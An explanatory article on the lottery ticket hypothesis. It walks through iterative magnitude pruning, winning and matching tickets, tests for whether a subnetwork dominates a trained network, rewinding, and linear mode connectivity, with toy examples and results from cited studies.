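# How a sparse, near-optimal subnetwork could come to dominate the training of a neural network

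## What does it mean for a subnetwork to win, and to dominate?

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large neural network with random starting weights contains a much smaller network that, trained by itself, would perform as well as the whole. Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed this in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* after experiments with image classifiers. They also raised the idea that ordinary training of the large network works by picking out one of these small networks and building it up. If that is right, a small part of a trained network may end up determining nearly everything the network does. People often use the same name for both ideas, and often treat evidence that good small networks exist as evidence that training favours them.

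### Weights, training and pruning

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. One common rule is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

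Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs on a set of examples get further from the right answers. Gradient descent calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. A training run repeats this step thousands of times. Most runs use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step. The initial weights are chosen at random, which is called random initialisation. Without that randomness, neurons in the same layer would start out identical, get identical updates and never learn to do different things. After training, researchers measure the network's accuracy on test examples that were not used in training.

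Pruning deletes weights from a network, usually after training. The most common method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Frankle and Carbin cite earlier work in which networks kept their accuracy after more than 90% of their weights were removed. Researchers had also tried training only the remaining weights from the start, but these sparse networks reached lower accuracy than the originals. This discrepancy led to the lottery ticket experiments.

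Pruning leaves a subnetwork, which is the original network with some of its weights fixed at zero. A mask is a list that records which weights were kept, with a one for each weight kept and a zero for each removed.

### Sixty-four subnetworks, six numbers

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons and one output:

y = w₅ · ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) + w₆ · ReLU(w₃x₁ + w₄x₂)

A mask keeps or deletes each of the six weights, so there are 2⁶ = 64 masks and 64 subnetworks, including the full network and the empty one. Many are useless. A mask that keeps w₁ and w₂ but deletes w₅ disconnects the neuron they feed from the output, and 25 of the 64 subnetworks output zero for every input. The number of subnetworks doubles with each added weight. The smallest network in Frankle and Carbin's experiments has about 266,000 weights, so its number of subnetworks has about 80,000 digits.

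But the small network still has only six weights to adjust. Each weight belongs to 32 of the 64 subnetworks, so the subnetworks are not separate like lottery tickets, and a training step that changes w₅ changes 32 of them at once, good and bad alike. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) describes dropout, a training technique that switches off a random set of neurons for each example, as training a family of subnetworks that share the same parameters. As the essay *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* points out, a neuron's output combines all the subnetworks that include the neuron, in general exponentially many, so a good subnetwork may have no neuron that expresses its answer.

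A subnetwork can therefore behave differently inside the full network and outside it. Suppose w₁ = 1, w₂ = −2, and both inputs equal 1. In the full network, the upper neuron's sum is −1, so ReLU outputs zero. If w₂ is deleted, the sum becomes 1 and the neuron is active. This also affects training, because the slope of the loss with respect to w₅ is proportional to that neuron's output. On this example, gradient descent doesn't change w₅ in the full network, but would change it in the subnetwork if the subnetwork's output were wrong.

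### The hypothesis and the conjecture

The formal hypothesis concerns only training in isolation. Write θ₀ for the random starting weights of the full network. Train it, and suppose that after j steps it reaches its lowest loss on a held-out validation set, with test accuracy a. Now pick a mask m and go back to the start. The expression m ⊙ θ₀ means the starting weights multiplied entry by entry with the mask, so that the deleted ones become zero. Train this sparse network, holding the mask fixed, and suppose that it reaches its own lowest validation loss after j′ steps, with test accuracy a′. Frankle and Carbin predict that there is some mask m for which

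- a′ ≥ a (accuracy at least as high),
- j′ ≤ j (training time no longer), and
- the number of ones in m is far smaller than the number of weights in θ₀.

A subnetwork that meets these conditions is a winning ticket. Without the sparsity condition, the claim would be trivial, because a mask of all ones meets the other two. "Far smaller" has no fixed threshold, but the tickets Frankle and Carbin report mostly keep 10–20% of the weights or fewer.

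Producing one mask is enough to support the claim that some mask exists. Frankle and Carbin trained the full network, pruned its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again. Their mask therefore comes from a network that has already finished training. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), the hypothesis holds broadly, but identifying tickets before training remains highly non-trivial.

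Frankle and Carbin made a separate conjecture about what happens inside the full network while it trains. Their lottery ticket conjecture is that stochastic gradient descent "seeks out and trains a well-initialized subnetwork". On this view, large networks are easier to train because they contain more combinations of weights that might be winning tickets. They called the conjecture untested.

Gradient descent updates every weight at once to reduce a single loss, without comparing subnetworks, so "seeks out" can't be taken literally. The conjecture becomes testable if the phrase means that weights which happened to start in a favourable arrangement change so that they come to produce the network's output. The isolation experiment cannot establish this by itself. In a discussion of the essay *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis*, one commenter notes that the weights a ticket reaches when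 trained alone need not be the weights the same connections reach during the original run.

Later writers have not always separated the hypothesis from the conjecture. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) includes in the hypothesis the idea that the full network is a search space in which training algorithms identify the winning subnetworks. The essay *exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis* seems right to separate the two, arguing that the evidence for the hypothesis is fairly uncontroversial while the truth of the conjecture remains unclear.

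An informal version of the conjecture, which circulates on AI alignment forums, goes further. In this version, quoted in *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a random network already contains a subnetwork that is decent at the task, and training reinforces that subnetwork and dampens all the others. The two added claims, that the subnetwork is decent before any training and that training suppresses the rest, are contested, and the original experiments don't imply either.

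The six-weight network shows how a subnetwork could win when trained alone without dominating the full network. Suppose that the right answer is ReLU(x₁), and that training ends with w₁ = w₃ = 1, w₂ = w₄ = 0 and w₅ = w₆ = 0.5. Each hidden neuron supplies half the answer, so neither dominates. If we keep only w₁ and w₅ and train that pair alone, w₅ can rise to 1. Those two weights then match the full network exactly, though whether they do so in as few steps depends on the starting values.

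### Three meanings of "near-optimal"

Here, a subnetwork is near-optimal if its loss is within a stated margin of the trained full network's loss. The term is ambiguous unless we also specify which weights the mask applies to.

| Moment | Network under test | What a small loss shows |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The mask applied to the random starting weights | The subnetwork is a strong ticket: deleting weights is enough to make it perform well |
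| After training alone | The masked network, trained by itself from its starting weights | The subnetwork can learn the task without the rest; if it also matches the full network in accuracy and time, it is a winning ticket |
| Inside the trained network | The mask applied to the full network's final weights, with no further training | The full network can do without the weights outside the mask |

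Whether the pair w₁, w₅ passes depends on when we test it. If the weights start near zero, the pair fails before training because it outputs almost nothing. It passes after being trained on its own, but it fails inside the trained full network, where it outputs half the right answer.

The existence of strong tickets, which perform well before any training, doesn't settle whether the informal version is true. *exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis* lists several proofs that strong tickets exist in random networks sufficiently larger than the network the tickets imitate. These proofs concern what a mask can select from random weights, not whether gradient descent on the unmasked network would ever favour the same connections. The small example with w₂ = −2 shows one reason to doubt that it would, because the connections may do nothing useful until the mask has removed their neighbours.

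For a claim about dominance, only performance inside the trained network counts directly.

### Testing for dominance

A subnetwork dominates when it reproduces the full network's outputs on its own and the remaining weights add little. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on a puzzle whose answer depends on three of its forty inputs. They tracked a small group of neurons, comparing it with all the remaining neurons and with a random control group of the same size.

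One measurement is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A subnetwork's share is its squared norm divided by the full network's, so the shares of a subnetwork and its complement (the weights outside it) add up to one. Merrill and colleagues plotted the average norm per neuron, which can give a different impression. Ten neurons of norm 3 have ten times the average norm of 990 neurons of norm 0.3, but hold only about half of the total squared norm.

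Another measure is agreement, which is how often the subnetwork, run alone, makes the same prediction as the full network. Researchers who study circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, call this faithfulness. It differs from accuracy because two networks can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different examples. The random control group matters here because a useless subnetwork may agree half the time by chance on a task with two possible answers.

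The remaining test is to delete the subnetwork and measure how badly its complement performs. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) uses this test to measure completeness, meaning whether a circuit contains everything the network uses for the task. If the circuit is complete, the network should perform poorly without it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) takes the same approach. One can also delete the complement and record the rise in loss, which is a stricter check on the subnetwork's outputs than agreement on labels.

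The agreement and removal tests have to be used together because networks often contain spare copies of the same computation. In the earlier network, each hidden neuron supplies half of ReLU(x₁). If we only check whether the output is above zero, either neuron alone agrees with the full network on every input, but deleting either one changes no decision, so neither dominates. Beyond this toy example, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several different circuits that replicated one network's behaviour with zero error in controlled experiments on small networks. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) observes that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, whereas one that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique.

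Testing by removal alone can also mislead. If two parts work in sequence, deleting either ruins the output, though neither could produce it alone. Redundancy can also hide a part's role. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes that a component may affect behaviour only once the primary circuit is gone. The result also depends on how the network was trained. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested both subnetworks and their complements. They trained their image models without dropout because dropout makes a network more robust to losing a subnetwork.

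A subnetwork's size also matters, because the full network passes every test of this kind. Merrill and colleagues accounted for size by defining an active subnetwork. They ranked the hidden neurons by the norm of their incoming weights, removed those with the smallest norms first, and kept the smallest set that still reproduced all of the full network's predictions on the chosen inputs. This set matches the full network by construction when it is selected, so the informative measurements are how few neurons it contains, how well those neurons performed earlier in training, and how well the other neurons perform without them.

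### Why a large norm proves little

The norm is the easiest of these measurements to take and the weakest as evidence. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) gives the simplest case. A single ReLU neuron with incoming weights u and outgoing weight v computes v · ReLU(u · x). Multiplying u by any positive number λ and dividing v by λ leaves the output unchanged for every input. If two neurons each have one incoming and one outgoing weight, all equal to 1, each neuron has half the squared norm. Rescaling one of them with λ = 10 changes its weights to 10 and 0.1 and raises its share to 98%, but the network still computes the same function. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the same rescaling for every hidden neuron in a deep ReLU network. Other measures of importance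 have the same defect. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that rescaling can arbitrarily reorder a ranking of neurons by how much their activity varies.

Training does not pick λ arbitrarily, so the measurement is still partly valid. Weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, favours making the two weights equal in size, because that minimises the sum of their squares for a fixed product. Merrill and colleagues trained with weight decay, so norms in their network are easier to compare than in the worst case.

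Even with balance, a large weight may not be useful. Two neurons with the same large incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights cancel each other's contributions exactly. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) examined "super weights", individual weights whose removal cripples some language models, and tried to find them in other models by size alone. In two of those models, setting the largest weights to zero had no effect on any of the three performance measures.

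## What did the first lottery-ticket experiments show about the winning weights?

Frankle and Carbin chose their subnetworks by weight size alone, and those subnetworks trained well, even though a large weight may do nothing useful. Their main test network, Lenet-300-100, classifies images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Each of an image's 784 pixels connects to 300 neurons, which connect to 100 more, which connect to ten output neurons, one per digit. The network has about 266,000 weights in total.

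### Train, prune, reset

The procedure, iterative magnitude pruning, runs as follows:

1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network for 50,000 steps, each on a batch of 60 images.
3. In each layer, delete the 20% of the remaining weights with the smallest absolute values. In the output layer, which has only 1,000 weights, delete 10%.
4. Return every surviving weight to its saved starting value.
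5. Repeat from step 2 with the sparser network.

Each round removes about a fifth of the remaining weights, so about 21% are left after seven rounds and 3.6% (roughly 9,500 weights) after fifteen. Finding the 3.6% ticket therefore takes fifteen complete training runs, and only the first trains the full network. Every later cut depends on the sizes that weights reach when an already sparse network is trained.

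Frankle and Carbin also tried doing all the pruning in a single round. This produced winning tickets, and average test accuracy stayed above the full network's with as few as about 5% of the weights left. But iterative pruning found tickets that learned faster and were more accurate at small sizes. Resetting the remaining weights to their initial values after every round also helped. When the weights kept their trained values between rounds and were reset only at the end, the tickets' learning speed and accuracy fell sooner as they shrank.

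### Smaller networks that learn faster

With 21% of its weights left, the MNIST network reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network did. Test accuracy peaked with 13.5% left, a little over 0.3 percentage points above the full network's. Further pruning slowed learning and lowered accuracy, and with 3.6% left, both were back at the full network's level.

The effect was larger on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Frankle and Carbin used three convolutional networks, which apply small filters of weights across the whole image. The networks, Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, are named for their number of convolutional layers.

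| Network | Weights | Fastest learning, relative to the full network | Largest gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet (MNIST) | 266,000 | 1.6 times as fast, with 21.1% of weights left | 0.3 points, with 13.5% left |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.5 times, with 8.8% left | 3.4 points, with 4.6% left |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5 times, with 9.2% left | 3.5 points, with 11.1% left |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 2.5 times, with 15.1% left | 3.3 points, with 26.4% left |

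All three convolutional networks stayed above their original average accuracy until only about 2% of the weights remained. The procedure failed on two deeper networks at the usual high learning rates, a problem that later work addressed by rewinding.

To test whether the mask alone explains these results, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask and drew new random starting weights. On MNIST, with 21% of the weights left, these networks took 2.51 times as many steps to reach minimum validation loss as the winning ticket, and about one and a half times as many as the full network. They were also half a percentage point less accurate than the ticket. Both versions eventually fitted the training images perfectly, so the ticket's lasting advantage was its accuracy on new images.

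The mask itself helped on MNIST, where reinitialised tickets beat networks with random masks of the same size. Frankle and Carbin suggest this is because the digits sit in the middle of the image, so connections from the edge pixels are of little use, and pruning removes them. On the convolutional networks, reinitialised tickets did no better than randomly pruned networks.

The experiments also tested whether larger networks contain better tickets, as the lottery ticket conjecture would suggest. Among tickets with the same number of weights, those from larger networks were more accurate. This might be because gradient descent had more subnetworks to draw on, but a larger network also has more neurons, so it can contain sparse arrangements that a smaller one can't. However, the number of weights needed to match the original network's accuracy hardly changed with network size, and was between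 about 9,000 and 15,000 in every case.

### Where the surviving weights started

When Frankle and Carbin trained the MNIST network with plain stochastic gradient descent, weights that started far from zero were more likely to survive pruning, so the survivors' starting values formed two peaks, one on each side of zero. With Adam, the variant of gradient descent used in the main experiments, the same happened in every layer except the first.

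To test whether small weights could be removed before training, Frankle and Carbin deleted the weights with the smallest starting values and trained the rest. The resulting network did worse than one that used a mask from iterative pruning with fresh random weights. They also tried redrawing a ticket's starting weights from the starting values of the surviving weights. This worked little better than ordinary reinitialisation, so a ticket depends on which connection gets which starting value, not just on the general size of the values.

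The exact starting values matter much less. Frankle and Carbin added random noise to the tickets' starting weights in multiples of σ, the standard deviation of the layer's original starting weights. Noise of 0.5σ barely changed accuracy. At 3σ, the noise was larger than most of the weights, but the tickets still beat reinitialised ones.

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found a likely reason in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* by repeating the experiments on the same kinds of network and varying how they reset the surviving weights. New random values worked much better if each weight kept its original sign. The tickets trained well even when every surviving weight in a layer had the same absolute value, as long as the original signs were kept.

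This fits the noise results. A weight that starts at σ changes sign about 2% of the time under noise of 0.5σ, and about 37% of the time under noise of 3σ. Even the heaviest noise preserves more signs than a fresh random draw, which gets only half of them right. If this is the explanation, a ticket's "lucky" start depends much more on the signs of its weights than on their exact values.

### How far they moved

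Frankle and Carbin considered two reasons why a ticket's starting weights might help. The weights might already be near their trained values, in which case they should move less than other weights. Or they might start where gradient descent can make good progress, in which case they should move more.

Frankle and Carbin went back to the original training run of the full network and compared the weights that later made up the ticket with the rest. The ticket's weights had changed more and were more likely to have moved away from zero. They took this as evidence against the idea that tickets start close to the optimum.

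This is also the closest the 2018 experiments come to testing the conjecture, because it concerns the full network during its own training. If gradient descent builds up a favoured subnetwork, we would expect that subnetwork's weights to grow more than the others. Frankle and Carbin mention that winning tickets could be a natural part of how networks train, but they also give a rival explanation, that magnitude pruning selects weights that grew.

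A simple calculation shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose each weight starts at a random value, and training adds a random change with the same spread, unrelated to anything useful. Only the 20% of weights that end up furthest from zero are kept. A weight is more likely to be kept if it received a big push away from zero, so the survivors will have moved further than the rest. With bell-shaped distributions, their typical (root-mean-square) movement is about 1.7 times that of the discarded weights. They also start further from zero on average, as many of the real survivors did. Both patterns appear even though no weight is better than any other.

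The real bias is probably weaker than this, because the calculation is for a single cut. In iterative pruning, only the first cut uses weight sizes from the full network's training run. Later cuts use sizes from sparse networks, which would reproduce the bias only to the extent that the same weights tend to grow in each run. If they do, that would be mildly interesting for the conjecture, but the comparison in the 2018 paper can't show whether growth caused a weight's success or only got it selected.

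Zhou and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing a mask, including keeping the weights whose absolute values had increased most during training. This worked as well as keeping the largest final weights, and slightly better on Conv-2 and Conv-4, so growth helps identify trainable subnetworks. But they also judged each mask by resetting the weights and training the subnetwork alone, so their results don't show that the full network relied on these subnetworks.

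They also pointed out that pruning and resetting treat growing and shrinking weights differently. A weight that grew during training is reset to its initial value. A weight that shrank is more likely to be among the smallest, which pruning sets to zero, moving it further in the direction it moved during training. The mask therefore preserves some of what the network learned.

To check this, Zhou and colleagues froze deleted weights at their starting values instead of at zero. The networks generally did worse, except at high levels of pruning. They then set deleted weights to zero only if they had shrunk during training, and froze the rest at their starting values. This matched the original procedure at low levels of pruning and beat it at high levels. The zeros in a winning ticket therefore carry information from later in training, so the ticket is more than a piece of the untrained network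 that happened to be good.

### Tickets find their way back to an earlier solution

The winning weights may still have had a helpful head start, despite their large movements. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) took a small convolutional network that had been trained on MNIST and pruned of 95% of its weights, and measured how far other sets of weights with the same mask were from it. The ticket's starting weights were 13.61 from the pruned network's weights, while fresh random weights were 17.46 away.

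This is compatible with Frankle and Carbin's finding because the comparisons are different. Suppose a surviving weight starts at 1 and ends at 3, while a deleted one goes from 0.2 to 0.1. The survivor moved twenty times as far as the deleted weight. But if the survivor had started at a fresh random value, drawn from a distribution centred on zero, it would on average have been about 3 away from its final value instead of 2.

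Selection also shortens the starting distance, so a shorter distance is not strong evidence that the tickets are special. In the calculation above, the surviving weights start at about half the distance of a fresh draw. What happens after training is more informative. Evci and colleagues found that trained tickets ended up more than three times closer to the pruned network than sparse networks trained from random weights did. They also found no barrier of high loss on the straight line from a trained ticket's weights to the pruned network's, but they did find one on the line from the randomly started networks.

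The trained tickets also made predictions similar to the pruned network's. On MNIST, they disagreed with it on 0.89% of test images, compared with 2.78% for networks trained from random weights. Tickets for ResNet-50, a much larger image classifier, showed the same pattern when their weights were reset to those from an early step of training. Evci and colleagues conclude that tickets succeed by relearning the solution they came from. If so, the starting weights help mainly because they lead back to a solution found in an earlier training run.

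### Choosing weights by size or by certainty

All these masks depend on the size of the weights, or on how it changed. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues, 2026) made it possible to ask whether size is the right criterion. It applied iterative pruning to Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight is a bell curve instead of a single number. Training adjusts the curve's mean, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, which measures how uncertain the weight is, so a small weight can be either certain or uncertain.

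They compared three scores, each time deleting the weights that scored lowest:

- |μ|, the size of the mean, which ignores uncertainty;
- |μ|/σ, which favours weights that are large relative to their uncertainty;
- √(μ² + σ²), which rises with both size and uncertainty.

The choice of score can change which weight is kept. If one weight has μ = 0.04 and σ = 0.01, and another has μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.05, the first weight ranks higher under the first two scores. The second weight, which is close to zero on average but very uncertain, ranks higher under the third.

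Kuhn and colleagues tested the scores on three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, deleting 20% of the remaining weights in each of 20 rounds. On VGG11, a convolutional network, the choice of score made no visible difference. On ResNet-18, another convolutional network, the third score did worse only after more than 98% of the weights had been deleted. On ViT-tiny, a small vision transformer, the third score failed badly, with accuracy falling steadily as pruning went on. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that pruning should rely first on the size of the mean and second on the standard deviation.

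The Bayesian networks contained winning tickets much like those in ordinary networks. In almost all cases, these tickets matched the full network's accuracy until about 90% of the weights had been removed. So a weight's size remains a useful guide even when a measure of certainty is available. But choosing by |μ| has the same bias towards weights that grew, so the experiment doesn't remove the problem that Frankle and Carbin raised.

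Its control experiments are perhaps more relevant to the idea of a special subnetwork. Kuhn and colleagues redrew the tickets' starting weights and, separately, shuffled the masks within each layer, which kept the number of surviving weights per layer the same. On ResNet-18 and VGG11, both versions came close to the winning ticket's accuracy but stayed below it. When they shuffled the mask across the whole network, or gave every layer the same sparsity, the benefit disappeared. In these two networks, the benefit seems to come more from how many weights each layer keeps than from which ones. Only the vision transformer needed the particular combination of mask and starting weights.

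These results come from one dataset and one method of training Bayesian networks. Kuhn and colleagues based their error bars on repeated predictions by the same trained networks, so the error bars don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

### Why success alone is not success inside the full network

The winning tickets found on MNIST are thinned versions of the whole network rather than compact groups of neurons. Frankle and Carbin counted the surviving connections into each neuron and found them spread fairly evenly. With 21% of the weights left, each neuron in the first hidden layer kept roughly 165 of its 784 inputs. Outgoing connections were less even in the networks trained with Adam, where some neurons and pixels kept far more than others.

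Pruning therefore removes about 620 inputs from each of those neurons, and retraining lets the surviving weights adapt to the missing inputs. Good accuracy after retraining doesn't show that those weights were already performing the task before pruning.

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, give an example of a mask that sharply lowers a trained network's accuracy but selects weights that train well on their own. They trained small networks to evaluate logical formulas of the form "all of these four inputs are on, or all of those four are, and so on". Their mask kept the 25% of hidden-layer weights with the largest final values. In a representative run, the full trained network had an accuracy of 0.978. Accuracy fell to 0.725 when they applied the mask without retraining, and recovered to 0.963 when they reset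 the surviving weights and trained them alone.

This subnetwork fails the standard for dominance because of the drop to 0.725. It is still close to a winning ticket, since it falls only 1.5 percentage points short of the full network when trained alone. Oddly, the same mask did better on the untrained starting weights, at 0.856, than on the trained ones.

The networks in this study are simple enough that one can see which neuron handles which part of the formula. A neuron that responds positively to all four inputs of one group is roughly a detector for that group. Bebchuk and Shavit found that the full network and the retrained ticket had similar accuracy but divided this work among their neurons very differently. In one case, retraining moved a detector to a neuron with fewer detectors from one that would otherwise have had four.

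Bebchuk and Shavit caution that their findings come from a toy setting. In the image classifiers that Evci and colleagues studied, by contrast, tickets returned to nearly the same solution. But that solution belonged to a network that had already been pruned, so retraining a ticket can't show how much the full network had depended on those weights before pruning.

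## When in training is the winning subnetwork settled?

Frankle and Carbin's procedure resets every surviving weight to its value before training. This works in small networks but often fails in large ones. Resetting the weights to their values from an early training step fixes the problem, which suggests that the random starting weights alone don't determine which subnetwork wins and that the first few per cent of training matter a great deal.

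### Tickets that win only at low learning rates

The learning rate sets how far gradient descent moves the weights at each step. Standard training of image classifiers starts with a high rate and lowers it later, whereas Frankle and Carbin mostly used low rates throughout. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, tested whether this makes a difference. They pruned two classifiers in a single round, then trained the remaining weights from either their original starting values or new random ones. With 80% of the weights pruned, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as follows:

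| Network | Starting learning rate | Full network | Pruned, original starting weights | Pruned, new random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 92.69% | 92.75% | 92.07% |
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 93.76% | 93.74% | 93.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 91.06% | 90.92% | 89.71% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 93.48% | 91.83% | 91.69% |

At the low learning rate, starting from the original weights instead of new random ones raised accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points on VGG-16 and 1.2 on ResNet-50. At the high rate, the advantage was too small to distinguish from variation between runs. The high rate also produced more accurate networks overall. A pruned ResNet-50 trained from new random weights at the high rate was more accurate than the supposed winning ticket trained at the low rate.

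When Liu and colleagues removed whole filters instead of individual weights, the original starting weights gave no advantage at either rate. They concluded that this kind of pruning is useful mainly for finding a good architecture. That conclusion doesn't hold for every kind of pruning. On ImageNet, a much larger photo collection with 1,000 categories, they removed 60% of ResNet-50's individual weights. The network reached 76.09% accuracy when it kept its trained weights and continued training, but only 74.91% when it restarted from random ones, even with extra training.

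Too little training can also make a ticket look better than it is. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, trained ResNet-20, a small classifier, with a learning rate of 0.005. After about 78 passes through the training data, the full network was 88.0% accurate and the ticket 87.1%. After 160 passes, they reached 89.6% and 87.4%, so the gap grew from 0.9 to 2.2 points. With a learning rate of 0.1, the full network reached 92.3%.

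Ma and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter standard. A "jackpot" ticket must match the full network at the full network's best learning rate, and clearly beat both the same mask with new random weights and a small dense network with the same number of weights. On CIFAR-10, they counted a gap of up to 0.5 points as a match. They found no clear jackpot tickets in any of the networks they tested, though MobileNet-v1 on CIFAR-10 came close. Most networks on small datasets did have "secondary prize" tickets, which match the full network only when both train at the same, often low, learning rate. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 had no secondary prize tickets on ImageNet.

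Ma and colleagues also offer a reason why low learning rates help. They checked whether the largest weights at the start were still among the largest at the end. At low rates, the overlap was greater than chance, so the starting weights carried some information about the trained network. When the overlap disappeared, it no longer mattered whether the ticket got its old starting weights or new ones. A low learning rate may therefore favour the lottery ticket hypothesis simply because it keeps a network closer to its starting weights.

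### Going back to an early step

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, changed one part of the procedure. They trained the full network for a small number of steps, k, and saved its weights, W_k. After training to the end and pruning, they reset the surviving weights to W_k instead of the random starting weights. This is called rewinding. In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they found subnetworks with 80% of the weights removed that could start from epoch 6 of 90 and finish training with no loss of accuracy. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

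*Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* restates the hypothesis using weights from early in training. If the full network reaches accuracy a\* in T\* steps, there should be a step k, much smaller than T\*, and a sparse mask m such that the subnetwork m ⊙ W_k reaches at least a\* in no more than T\* − k further steps, where W_k is the full network's weights at step k.

This claim is weaker than the original. The weights W_k come from training the full network, so the subnetwork has benefited from k steps of training alongside weights that pruning later removes. A rewound subnetwork isn't strictly a winning ticket, because it doesn't start from random weights. Researchers call it a matching subnetwork if it reaches the full network's accuracy.

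The same paper compares the weights a subnetwork reaches when trained alone with the weights the same connections reach inside the full network, which bears on the lottery ticket conjecture. On MNIST, with 10.7% of the weights left, the distance was 48.1 for winning tickets and 75.7 for random subnetworks of the same size. On ResNet-20 at the usual learning rate, where the original recipe fails, the distances were 54.4 and 53.4. So a successful ticket ends up closer than a random subnetwork to the weights its connections reach in the full network.

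Even so, two copies of the MNIST ticket, trained alone on the same data in different orders, ended up only 20.7 apart. Removing the rest of the network shifted the ticket's final weights more than twice as far as reshuffling the data did, so the weights outside the ticket had some influence on how it trained.

Rewinding shortened these distances in the deeper networks. They fell most as the rewinding point moved through the first 500 steps for ResNet-20 and the first 100 for VGG-19. Some of this decrease is automatic, because a later start leaves less time to drift apart, but the distances shrank less for random subnetworks rewound to the same steps.

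### The straight line between two copies

Distances between weights are hard to interpret, because two networks can be far apart and still compute nearly the same thing. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used a different test:

1. Train a network for k steps and make two copies of it.
2. Train both copies to the end, giving each the training images in a different random order. Call their final weights W₁ and W₂.
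3. Construct 30 networks along the straight line between them, with weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ for evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1.
4. Find the highest error on the line and subtract the average error of the two copies. The result is the error barrier.

If two copies have errors of 8% and 9%, and the worst network between them has an error of 60%, the barrier is 51.5 points. Frankle and colleagues treated anything under 2 points as no barrier. When the barrier is that small, the two copies are linearly mode connected, meaning they lie in the same low-error region, and the network is stable at step k.

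The six-weight network from earlier shows how a barrier can arise between two perfect networks. Suppose the target function is ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). In one copy, the upper neuron handles x₁ and the lower neuron handles x₂, so w₁ = w₄ = 1, w₂ = w₃ = 0, w₅ = 1 and w₆ = −1. In the other copy, the neurons are swapped, so w₁ = w₄ = 0, w₂ = w₃ = 1, w₅ = −1 and w₆ = 1. Both copies are correct on every input. Halfway between them, all four incoming weights are 0.5 and both outgoing weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. If the starting weights don't determine which neuron handles which input, the order of the data might determine it.

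The table shows when each network became stable and how far the original recipe fell short when it reset the weights to their values at step zero.

| Network and dataset | Shortfall of sparse network reset to step zero | Full network becomes stable | Sparse network becomes stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.1 points | From the start | From the start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3.2 points | Step 2,000 (3% of training) | Step 500 (0.8%) |
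| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 2.8 points | Step 1,000 (1.6%) | Step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.4 points | Epoch 18 (20%) | Epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 2.4 points | Epoch 28 (16%) | Epoch 6 (3.5%) |

In the four larger networks, resetting the weights to step zero gave roughly the same accuracy as a random mask or new random weights. When Frankle and colleagues rewound to a later step instead, the sparse networks began to match the full ones at about the point where they became stable. In ResNet-20, the sparse network's error fell from about 11% to 8.5%, close to the full network's 8.3%.

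This also explains the learning-rate results. With a lower learning rate, or one that rises gradually at the start, the sparse versions of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were stable and matched the full networks from step zero. Except on MNIST, networks with random masks were not stable and did not match the full networks at these sparsities, no matter how late the rewind point was.

*When tickets are moved between networks, the more stable ones are also more accurate.* *The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) describes tickets adapted from ResNet-14 and ResNet-20 for use in the deeper ResNet-32. Along the straight line between the weights of two trained copies, accuracy dropped by at most 8.72% for tickets from ResNet-20 and by up to 69.72% for tickets from ResNet-14. The ResNet-14 tickets were also less accurate after training.

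Frankle and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps regardless of k, and the barriers were the same. Having less training time in which to separate therefore doesn't explain why late copies of these networks stay connected. The link between stability and accuracy holds only for fairly sparse networks. In ResNet-20, subnetworks with between 51.2% and 13.4% of the weights left became stable at about the same step as they became able to match the full network's accuracy. With more weights left, a subnetwork could match the full network before it was stable.

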